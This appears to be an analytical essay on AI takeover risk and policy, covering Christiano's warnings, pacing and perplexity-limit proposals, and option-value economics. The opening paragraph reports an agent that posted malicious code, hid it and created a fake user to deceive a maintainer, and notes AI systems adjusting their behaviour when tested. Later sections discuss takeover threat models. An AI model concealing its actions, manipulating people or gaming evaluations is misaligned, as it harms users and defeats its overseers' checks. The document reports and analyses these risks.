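There is now some direct evidence about concealment. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a November 2026 lecture in which Christiano said that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. Christiano also described an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a public software site to complete its task. The agent then tried to hide what it had done and created a fake user to persuade the software's maintainer that the code was acceptable. People discovered this attempt, but nobody can count the successful ones, if there were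 any.

Gradual harm can happen without deception. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test would have shown nothing wrong, because the damage to people's brains became clear only after decades and across a whole population. Wentworth applies this to AI using an older essay in which Christiano argues that trial and error makes AI good at whatever people can measure quickly, such as profit or the number of reported crimes. Eventually, improving those measures no longer gives people what they wanted, which was useful companies and less crime. For a while people notice and adjust the measures. Later the system becomes too complicated for them to judge, and the many automated processes that pursue the old measures resist reform. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper", and Bostrom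 had already used "whimpers" for futures in which the things people value disappear gradually but irrevocably.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, traces a similar process through institutions. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over those roles, institutions lose a reason to serve people, who also lose the means to make them do so. Companies that replace their workers can then use their wealth to influence the state, so losing influence in one area weakens people's influence in others. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh uses the term "accumulative risk" for many smaller disruptions that wear down a society's resilience until it collapses from a shock it could once have absorbed. She contrasts this with decisive risk, in which a single overwhelming event causes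 the collapse.

Gradual harm supports the conclusion that waiting is dangerous, but it does not fit the four steps well. There is no fatal first failure, and evidence keeps arriving throughout, while people's power to act on it declines. For most of that time, a society that adapted quickly enough could still recover, so gradual harm counts against slow adaptation more than against adaptation itself. For that reason, Bernardi and colleagues included a version of gradual harm in their scheme for adapting to AI.

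### Which steps are in dispute

Hardly anyone denies the first premise. Even Wildavsky, who defended trial and error, made an exception for difficulties from which a society could not recover. Narayanan and Kapoor can also accept the premise without giving up their case for resilience.

The second is almost true by definition if "sufficiently capable" means capable of overpowering everyone. The disagreement is about whether people will build such a system, whether it will be misaligned, and how it would gain its power. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's answers. They expect AI to pass human ability without a pause, as it did in the board game Go, where programs went in a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. They also think a superintelligent system would very likely pursue goals, and that those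 goals would be wrong if it were built with anything like today's methods. A reviewer for Lawfare, a site about law and national security, judged that Yudkowsky and Soares had not settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what would happen before anyone built the first superhuman system.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to give little power to a system that has not proved reliable. They treat power as something people hand over and can therefore withhold. Christiano wrote in 2022 that if very powerful misaligned systems were running on a server farm somewhere, humanity would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control of its future. On this view, a capable enough system could take power that nobody had offered, for instance by breaking into computers or manipulating people. Carefully managing access is a strong defence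 against today's systems, but its strength against much more capable ones is unknown.

Other AI systems might also stop a rogue one, just as rival states restrain each other. Yudkowsky expects superintelligent systems to make deals among themselves that leave humans out. He adds that relying on AIs to restrain each other, like any other plan, would have to work the first time.

Given the two premises, the third step is hard to reject without arguing that people could regain control after losing it. But the step covers only attempts that succeed. An AI with a one-in-ten chance of seizing power might try anyway if it expected a more capable rival to replace it soon. If the attempt failed, people would survive and could learn from something close to the fatal case.

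That leaves the fourth step, where defenders of adaptation have their strongest reply. "Before it exists" could mean before anybody builds a system capable of taking over, or it could mean that we must rely on theory alone because experiments on weaker systems are worthless. Only the first meaning follows from the argument. Yudkowsky says he never held the second view, though critics have often attributed it to him.

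### Christiano's reply in 2022

Christiano accepted in 2022 that people must align AI correctly on the first critical try, but argued that they can learn beforehand. He expected AI to improve gradually, with developers training their models continuously as capability rises, so no alignment method would have to make one large leap from weak systems to strong ones. Training also rewards impressive results, which makes it hard for a system to hide what it can do, so people would see somewhat less dangerous systems before the most dangerous ones. He expected AI to be helping researchers with alignment long before it could overpower humanity. Researchers could also study deception in advance by looking for it in models too weak to do much harm.

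Impressive results are better evidence of a model's abilities than of its intentions. A model can demonstrate all its abilities and still give no sign of how it would act with more freedom.

An alignment researcher discussing Yudkowsky and Soares's book extended the argument. AI might match a leading computer hacker, then a team of them, then the hackers of a powerful state, with time between stages to see which safety methods still worked. A tendency to act covertly would probably grow over several generations of models, and people would see it do damage well before it could kill everyone. The researcher thought disaster was still possible, but only if people "had many shots and missed them all". Another participant replied that developers could correct every deception they observed and still miss the one that mattered, because only a system with a real chance of taking over would fully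 test their monitoring.

Both positions allow that weaker systems teach something, but they differ over how much of it still applies at the point of no return, which is partly an empirical question. When the researcher asked what evidence from existing AI would change minds, one participant wanted models to almost never fail safety tests within their abilities, or people to fully understand how GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019, works. Clark thought anyone who warns of a danger should be able to name concrete demands like these. But the same participant said that even meeting them would probably not change their overall view, and another warned that developers who push a measured failure rate towards zero may only be teaching models to pass the measurement. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a reply to Wentworth, considers whether people could move carefully from a fairly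 powerful and roughly controlled system to one that reliably accepts correction, but it calls attempting this with a superintelligence reckless.

Christiano's 2022 essay also conceded much of the case for prevention. He thought companies could probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failures would not force them to solve it in time. He doubted there would be a clear alarm, or that the world would respond sensibly to one, and said Covid-19 had lowered his confidence further. He expected AI to go from having a large effect on the world to transforming it in years, possibly months. He thought the chance to experiment made the scientific problem much easier but did little for the institutional one, since people would still have to use the chance.

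### Christiano's warning in 2026

In an earlier interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano used a figure of about 10 per cent for the risk from misaligned AI, and acknowledged that many people worried about AI would put it higher. In November 2026, shortly after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" during three public lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them, even a president, would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

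In an interview that month with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano put the risk of AI takeover in the next year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if developers pressed ahead without precautions that slowed them down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace. His estimate of the takeover risk over three years was close to 50 per cent if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*). These are one expert's judgements, and Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that nobody has a sound method for producing such numbers applies to them too. They matter mainly because Christiano had argued for years, against Yudkowsky, that there would be room to experiment.

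Christiano has not given up the reasoning behind that view, but he now sees less time for experiment. AI increasingly does the work of AI research, and he fears an intelligence explosion, in which better AI produces better AI at a growing pace. Each system could be only a little better than the one before, and AI could still pass through all the useful stages for experiment in a few months. He also doubts that the companies' risk assessments would reveal a problem in time. He thinks that fixing the tests that models have learned to cheat should help with the next few generations, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The remaining hope is that AI systems will find the solution during the explosion itself, which still relies on learning along the way, perhaps too fast for people to check the answers.

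A defender of adaptation can accept this argument as a conditional but deny that the explosion is near, or that it would give AI systems power outside the laboratory. Anyone who thinks it may be near has a reason to act before the evidence is complete. In 2022, Christiano did not call for any such step, and thought "don't build powerful AI systems" was a difficult policy that would need more international cooperation than governments have often managed. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he now says AI companies should stop work on better algorithms "right now". He told Patel that the pause should last until the companies can protect their models and research secrets from theft. If a company waited for the explosion to begin before slowing down, someone might already have stolen its model, and slowing down might no longer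 stop the explosion.

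## The case for preparing early and acting at set warning levels

Christiano advises slowing down before an intelligence explosion begins, but it is hard to know when to act. This is the Collingridge dilemma, in which the effects of a new technology are hard to anticipate until it is too late to manage them easily.

The third position tries to avoid the dilemma by having people choose a response while they still have time to debate it, and carry it out only when a measurement shows that the danger is close. A river town does this when it decides in advance to evacuate if the water reaches a mark on the bridge. The town doesn't have to forecast the flood months ahead or wait for somebody to drown.

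### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out the best-known form of this approach for AI in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A developer promises that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y will be in place, and that it will delay the model's release, or even its further development, until they are. In one of Karnofsky's examples, a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and its developer would have to make sure ordinary users could not get that help.

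People who disagree about when a dangerous model will arrive can still commit to adding safeguards once a model reaches a set warning level. The commitment requires very little in the meantime from someone who expects no such model for twenty years, and it still provides safeguards next year if one appears by then. It doesn't depend on estimating the probability of a catastrophe, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is impossible. It also specifies what observation should change policy, which their own proposals do not. Several leading AI companies had published similar policies by 2024, and in May of that year, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risks.

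Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, applied similar reasoning to legislation in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He recalled that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers of AI would take or how to test for them, so an early law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents, so that later laws could be based on evidence.

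By June 2026 Amodei thought the evidence had arrived, chiefly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had made the threat to computer security clear. He wanted compulsory outside testing of models above a set amount of computing power, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and he wanted the government to be able to block any model that posed an unacceptable risk. He reserved stricter measures for a time when the most powerful systems resemble weaponizable nuclear materials more than aircraft. This trigger is much vaguer than a test of what a model can do, and two officials looking at the same model could disagree about whether it had been met.

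### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2025 that societies usually get some time to prepare for a dangerous AI capability. A new capability usually appears first in a few expensive models, and Toner called the time before it becomes widely available the adaptation buffer. She doubted that governments could permanently stop a capability from spreading, and wanted them to use the buffer to build defences.

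Suppose testers find that the most advanced model can help a beginner make a dangerous virus. Its developer can block such requests and watch for people who try to get around the safeguards. Before anyone can download a model with the same ability, health agencies can stock vaccines and legislators can require DNA suppliers to screen orders.

The buffer may be short, because the cost of matching a given model can fall quickly, as it did with GPT-3, and because the leading developers are close together. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

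The buffer protects much less against misaligned AI than against criminals. It is the time a capability takes to reach people whom the developer would never have chosen to give it to. A misaligned system could be dangerous on the computers of the company that trained it, without anyone copying it. The buffer would still help people prepare for later, more careless developers, but only if the first developer had kept control of its system. To prepare for the first dangerous system, people need a warning from systems that are not yet dangerous.

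### The timing condition

Whether a warning comes early enough depends on three lengths of time. Let D be the time from crossing the warning level to noticing that someone has crossed it, R the time the response then takes, and H the time from crossing the level to irreversible harm. The plan works only if

D + R < H.

Suppose a government sets its warning level at AI that can do half the work of an AI research team. In this example, with invented numbers, testers need 3 months to establish that a model has crossed the level, the government and companies then need 12 months to put controls in place, and irreversible harm comes 12 months after the crossing. The controls would be in place 15 months after the crossing, three months too late. Even if testers detected the crossing immediately, the plan would fail because the controls would still take the whole 12 months.

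| Plan (invented numbers, in months) | D | R | H | D + R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 3 | 12 | 12 | 15 | Fails by 3 |
| Lower warning level | 3 | 12 | 18 | 15 | Works, 3 to spare |
| Response built beforehand | 3 | 4 | 12 | 7 | Works, 5 to spare |
| Slower progress | 3 | 12 | 24 | 15 | Works, 9 to spare |

The government could lower the warning level to a quarter of the research team's work. If AI passed that point six months earlier, H would be 18 months. But a lower level would cause more false alarms, because some systems that cross it will never become dangerous.

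The government could also prepare its response beforehand, by passing the law, hiring the inspectors and rehearsing a shutdown, so that only 4 months of work remained after the alarm. This costs money even if the alarm never sounds, and the government may prepare for the wrong danger, which was Wildavsky's objection to prevention in general.

Developers could instead slow down after a warning level is crossed. At half speed, 12 months of development would take 24. The slowdown has to be agreed in advance too, because if it took a year to negotiate, it would begin just as the harm occurred.

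Real values are hard to find, especially for H, which nobody can observe until the harm has happened, so a sensible plan needs a wide margin. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, which would be disastrous but not necessarily irreversible. In June he had written that Congress can take several years to act. If irreversible harm followed soon after the botnet, a response that started with writing a law would come much too late.

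R is also uncertain because hiring inspectors takes a fairly predictable time, but making a very capable system reliably safe is a research problem with no known finishing date. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. If he is right, no achievable preparation would make R short enough, and people would have to set the warning level much lower or slow progress a great deal.

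### The proposals to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt the development of the most advanced AI. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) quotes the passage and remarks that a pause would be convenient for a company already earning billions. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported that Anthropic would spend the following months discussing with governments, researchers and rivals whether a coordinated slowdown could work.

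Amodei's September essay went further and called for "pacing", which he distinguished from halting. Companies would take long enough over each model to align and safeguard it, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He gave two reasons: AI was speeding up the development of its successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. His plan had three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

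1. Companies admit outside evaluators with access like that of employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not deceive or act coherently enough for researchers to learn much about dangerous ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thought current models would teach researchers a great deal, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This argument is about R, because extra time helps only when researchers can use it productively.

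*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. This would give testers time to find faults in the model before it influenced its successors.

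Anthropic also acted on its own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its model weights better and improve the model's alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier-advancing model to research greater capabilities. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. The trigger was therefore Anthropic's own judgement that its safeguards were inadequate for the next model. This resembles an if-then commitment, but without a public measurement to show whether the condition was met.

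Using the AI Futures Project's model, Lifland estimated that the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are so close together. Both can be right, since losing six weeks to a competitor can hurt a company even if dangerous AI arrives almost as soon.

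The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to each new model. In Lifland's model, if Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would be delayed by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every incremental improvement, would delay them by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively. These figures are medians from very wide distributions. The hypothetical plan above was three months late, so the longer wait would roughly make up the difference if irreversible harm required AI that could do nearly all white-collar work, but not if fully automated AI research were enough to cause it.

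Some readers doubted that the six-week delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one generation of models and was using its computers for the next stage, as it would have anyway. Another replied that if the delay were a sham, someone inside the company would probably expose it after such a public statement.

### A yardstick for the limit

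OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's second essay. The proposal calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but also argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would evolve, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That would be true if companies could call any safeguard sufficient.

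For a measure, Altman and Brockman pointed to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Eight days earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) had proposed that all developers track perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower perplexity means better prediction, which has accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Pretraining loss is the same quantity on a logarithmic scale.

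Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities once log-perplexity fell to roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but did not know what they would be. He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. One milestone might be a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

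Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's own figures, offered to collaborate, and called loss an excellent research tool with serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss reflects only pretraining, and models learn a great deal afterwards through reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks such as coding and are rewarded for success. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, so a limit on loss would have treated them as equals. Lorica also draws two problems with a cap from Anthropic's reply. Companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and they could use the waiting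 time to find better ways to train models.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could game the measure. For example, a company could train a model never to use the letter Z. The model's perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, because it would assign zero probability to a letter that does occur, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but catching subtler ones might require experts to read the training code and data. They also worry that companies under a cap would keep discovering better training methods without using them. If someone stole those methods, or a company abandoned the limit, capabilities could jump most of the way to where they would have been without it.

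Comparing different companies' models is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models break text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do. This lowers their perplexity per piece, so a naive comparison would make them look closer to any fixed limit. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve this fairly easily by testing every company's models on the same text. They support the proposal despite its faults, because even an imperfect standard would gain some time and people could amend it.

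Other ways of setting limits have similar problems. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power that companies spend on improving AI, but then someone must define what counts as improving AI. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, warn that companies may relabel their work to avoid the cap. Counting everything the companies do would be the simplest rule, but it would also restrict safety research. Westover and Sheffield therefore exempt some kinds of work and, in doubtful cases, would rather restrict harmless work than allow dangerous work.

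### Companies as their own judges

If Anthropic crosses a warning level, it is the company best placed to notice, but it loses money if it reports the crossing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing measures of how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Publishing these figures regularly could shorten D for everyone outside the company.

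Outside assessment also has limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and the redactions may even be good for safety, but they leave the public relying on METR's word.

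Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that companies should not set the pace. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to commercial ambition, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Karpf says the proposals would mostly require rivals to do what Anthropic already does, and he expects the company to revise them whenever they get in its way. Supervisors work inside banks, he adds, because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Without similar enforcement, he expects AI companies to capture their monitors, as Enron captured its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

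Amodei's second essay, published after Karpf wrote, answers part of the objection. In it, Amodei asks for a law that would let the government block a model's training or internal use, as well as its sale. He also wants any federal law to set a minimum, so that states can go further in most areas, and says that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits over harms they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who is often critical of Anthropic, quotes these last two proposals in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and strongly agrees with both.

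Lifland also supports the power to block models, even though he expects disputes over how dangerous each one is, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits. Karpf's complaint that the industry is shaping its own regulation still applies to a law that Anthropic helped design. Until such a law exists, Anthropic can shorten or drop its voluntary measures when it chooses.

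### Rivals who keep going

A company that stops at a warning level may let a less careful competitor overtake it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post used illustrative numbers to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If fast development has about an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic does it, and about 60 per cent when another company does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. But any company that believes it is more careful than the others can make the same calculation, and then none of them stops. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic races to stay ahead so that others will copy its safety practices, but this also encourages them to race.

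A joint limit would get the American companies out of this trap if all of them accepted it and someone could verify that they complied. China is a harder problem. Amodei still calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes slowing down within the American lead while keeping chip export controls. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the lead, and so would require an international agreement.

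Larsen and colleagues think it is already time to slow down, because alignment, security and society's readiness are all inadequate. Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

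## What decision theory says about harms that cannot be undone

Every proposal to slow AI down gives up some benefits now in return for time. In the 1970s, economists worked out when that trade is worth making, using examples from land use. A government that leaves a forest standing this year can still clear it next year, but it can't undo the clearing. If officials will know more next year about what the forest is worth, being able to decide then has value today, which economists call option value.

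### The value of waiting

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the idea in 1974, and Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road through the public forests around Paris. He proved that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

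Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument in its simplest form. An owner decides in each of two periods whether to develop a piece of land, and development is permanent. At the start of the second period the owner learns what development and preservation are each worth. An owner who has left the land alone can then choose the better one. A conventional analyst overlooks this and assumes that the owner will choose whichever looks better on average today. Option value is the difference:

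option value = E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

Here B₀ and B₁ are the second-period benefits of preserving and developing the land, and E is the probability-weighted average over the possibilities. The difference is never negative, because an owner who knows the benefits can always do at least as well as one who guesses. It is zero if the owner learns nothing by waiting, or if nothing the owner could learn would change the decision. Fisher admitted that he, like "generations of benefit/cost analysts", had also done the conventional calculation.

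The same reasoning applies to a new technology. Suppose one yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but has a 10 per cent chance of proving harmful in its first period of use, in which case people lose 30 and stop using it. Deploying it now is worth 10 + 9 − 3 = 16, where 10 is the first period's benefit, 9 is a 90 per cent chance of the second period's, and 3 is a 10 per cent chance of losing 30. This is clearly better than waiting one period while research shows whether the technology is safe. Waiting is worth only 9, because people give up the first benefit and get the second only if the technology is safe.

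Now suppose nobody can stop the harm once it starts, and its total damage is L. Deploying now is worth 19 − 0.1L and waiting is still worth 9, so waiting is better once L passes 100. Irreversibility matters because it makes L large. A harm of 30 per period is far below the cut-off if it ends after one period, but it adds up to 120 if it continues for four.

If we would learn nothing by waiting, the cut-off rises to 190. Deploying a period later would carry the same risk for a smaller benefit, so the only alternative worth considering is never deploying, which is worth 0. The conventional analyst uses this higher cut-off even when research is under way. With L at 150, the analyst approves deployment for its expected gain of 4, although waiting is worth 9.

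For any probability of harm p, waiting for a definite answer beats deploying now when

p × L > 10.

The expected harm has to exceed the one period of benefit that people give up by waiting.

Real research seldom gives a definite answer. Suppose it would detect the harm with probability r, and people deploy if it finds nothing. The cut-off for L is then 10 + 90/r, which is 110 if research detects the harm nine times in ten and 130 if it does so three times in four. If it detects the harm only half the time, the cut-off is 190, the same as with no research, because a clean result would leave too much risk to justify losing a period. This is a serious problem for tests of AI systems if, as Christiano reports, those systems can notice a test and adjust their behaviour to it.

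*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, published by the research institute Resources for the Future, finds that option value favours waiting in more cases than economists had recognised, but not when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Two economic models of AI lead to different advice about how fast to adopt it, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn that it is dangerous.

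*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses in the sectors that adopted it, and some of those sectors would be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether this will happen, but each year that passes without it makes it less likely. The best policy in this model is to begin with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and add others as confidence grows.

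In one numerical example, there is initially a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and the damage is one to five times what a sector produces. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that one is still coming falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year and the old one by 2 per cent.

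If the new technology grows by 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also reduces the loss from delay. The example discounts future benefits by 4 per cent a year, so when output grows by 3.8 per cent, output in the distant future counts for nearly as much as output today, and society loses little by reaching it somewhat later. Faster growth slows adoption only after some point, and early on it can speed adoption up because it widens the new technology's advantage over the old one.

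Private companies would adopt the technology sooner than this, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI spreading disinformation on social media, which may be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. They show that a government can improve on the market outcome by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and letting the others use it.

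This reasoning assumes that people learn about harms just by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover a harm only by using the technology. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. A full rollout would show whether AI is harmful, while a rollout to a tenth of the economy would have a one in ten chance of revealing the harm.

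When people can reverse adoption, learning by use favours adopting earlier. In Gans's model, with the first example's benefit of 10 and harm of 30 in each period of use, a planner who could learn nothing would adopt the technology only if the chance of harm were below one in three. A planner who learns from use should adopt it at any chance below one in two. At 40 per cent, the first period has an expected loss of 2, but the planner then knows whether the technology is harmful, and has a 60 per cent chance of gaining 10 in the second period.

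When adoption is permanent, the possibility of learning is a reason to adopt more slowly if the odds favour adoption, and a reason to begin if they are slightly against it. Suppose the chance of harm is again 10 per cent, and any sector that adopts the technology has to keep it. If the harm would cause a loss of 90 a period, the odds slightly favour adoption. A full rollout is worth 2, while starting with half the economy and expanding only if no harm appears is worth 3.5. If the loss would be 115 a period, the odds are slightly against adoption and a full rollout is worth −3. Starting with half is still worth about 0.4, which is better than never starting.

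Gans compares this with the case where people can learn in a laboratory without using the technology, as Acemoglu and Lensman in effect assume. Each entry shows how learning changes first-period adoption, compared with a planner who can't learn at all.

| How people learn of the harm | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Earlier | Later for an optimist, earlier for a pessimist |
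| In the laboratory | No change | Later for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

The two papers therefore differ less than their main recommendations suggest. Both advise caution when adoption is permanent and the odds look good. They differ most when adoption is reversible and the harm can be discovered only through use.

Which assumption fits depends on the kind of harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work when a product behaves the same way inside and outside the laboratory, as many medicines and building materials do. They work badly when harm comes from how people respond to the product. A test of a writing assistant would not show whether students with constant access to it lose the will to study, or eventually learn more from it. Similarly, the sepsis tool did well in its maker's tests but then missed most cases in hospitals.

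Gans writes mainly about job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity, and attributes most worries about catastrophe to a future artificial general intelligence. The model would fit that danger poorly because it assumes that half a rollout does half the damage, whereas a misaligned system might do the most damage from the computers of the company that built it. It also assumes that the planner is still in charge at the end of the first period. If the harm is terminal, people might learn the truth from using the system only when they can no longer act on it.

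Acemoglu and Lensman assume that disaster arrives at a steady rate, so in their model each quiet year is reassuring. But if AI becomes dangerous only above some level of capability, twenty quiet years below that level reveal little about the first system above it. Researchers also learn more in some periods than in others, which is why Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have taught them little. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning or add to the risk, but they leave both possibilities to later work.

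Resilience changes these calculations by reducing the harm. If better defences cut L from 150 to 90 in the first example, deploying now is worth 10 and waiting is worth 9, so deploying now becomes the better choice. In a related result, Gans concludes that when adoption is reversible and people learn by use, the more a society invests in limiting harm, the less it gains from hurrying to discover it. Gans also wants governments to fund several ways of building AI, because otherwise there may be no developed alternative to switch to when a harm appears in the dominant design.

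### Prevention can also be irreversible

So far the irreversible act has been deploying a technology, but preventing a harm can also require commitments that people can't reverse. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, gives the example of a pollution rule that forces a power company to install scrubbers on its chimneys. If the pollution later proves harmless, the company can't recover most of the money. The OECD mentions fishing fleets as another case of spending on equipment that has only one purpose.

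A government that may learn next year that pollution is harmless has a reason to delay installing scrubbers. If the pollution stays in the air for centuries, the government also has a reason to cut emissions now. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analysed this tension for pollutants that accumulate, using climate policy as an example. According to Pindyck, Kolstad had already shown that when cutting emissions has no sunk costs, faster learning is a reason to emit less at the start. When some costs are sunk, uncertainty can raise or lower early emissions.

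In Pindyck's basic model, the damage done by each ton of pollution rises and falls unpredictably, and the government decides when to pay a large sum to end emissions for good. Without uncertainty, it should act once the damage it would avoid is worth the cost. With uncertainty, it should wait until the damage reaches γ/(γ − 1) times that level, where γ is a number above 1 that gets smaller as the future becomes less certain. If the damage has no upward trend, the discount rate is 4 per cent and the damage varies by about 20 per cent a year, then γ is 2, and the government should wait until the damage is twice what an ordinary cost-benefit test would require.

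In another of Pindyck's calculations, the two kinds of irreversibility have opposite effects. If natural processes remove 2 per cent of the pollutant each year, the government should act when the stock reaches about 13 million tons. If the pollutant never disappears, the government should act much earlier, at 6.7 million. But if the stock's random variation is also four times as large, the threshold rises to 16.2 million.

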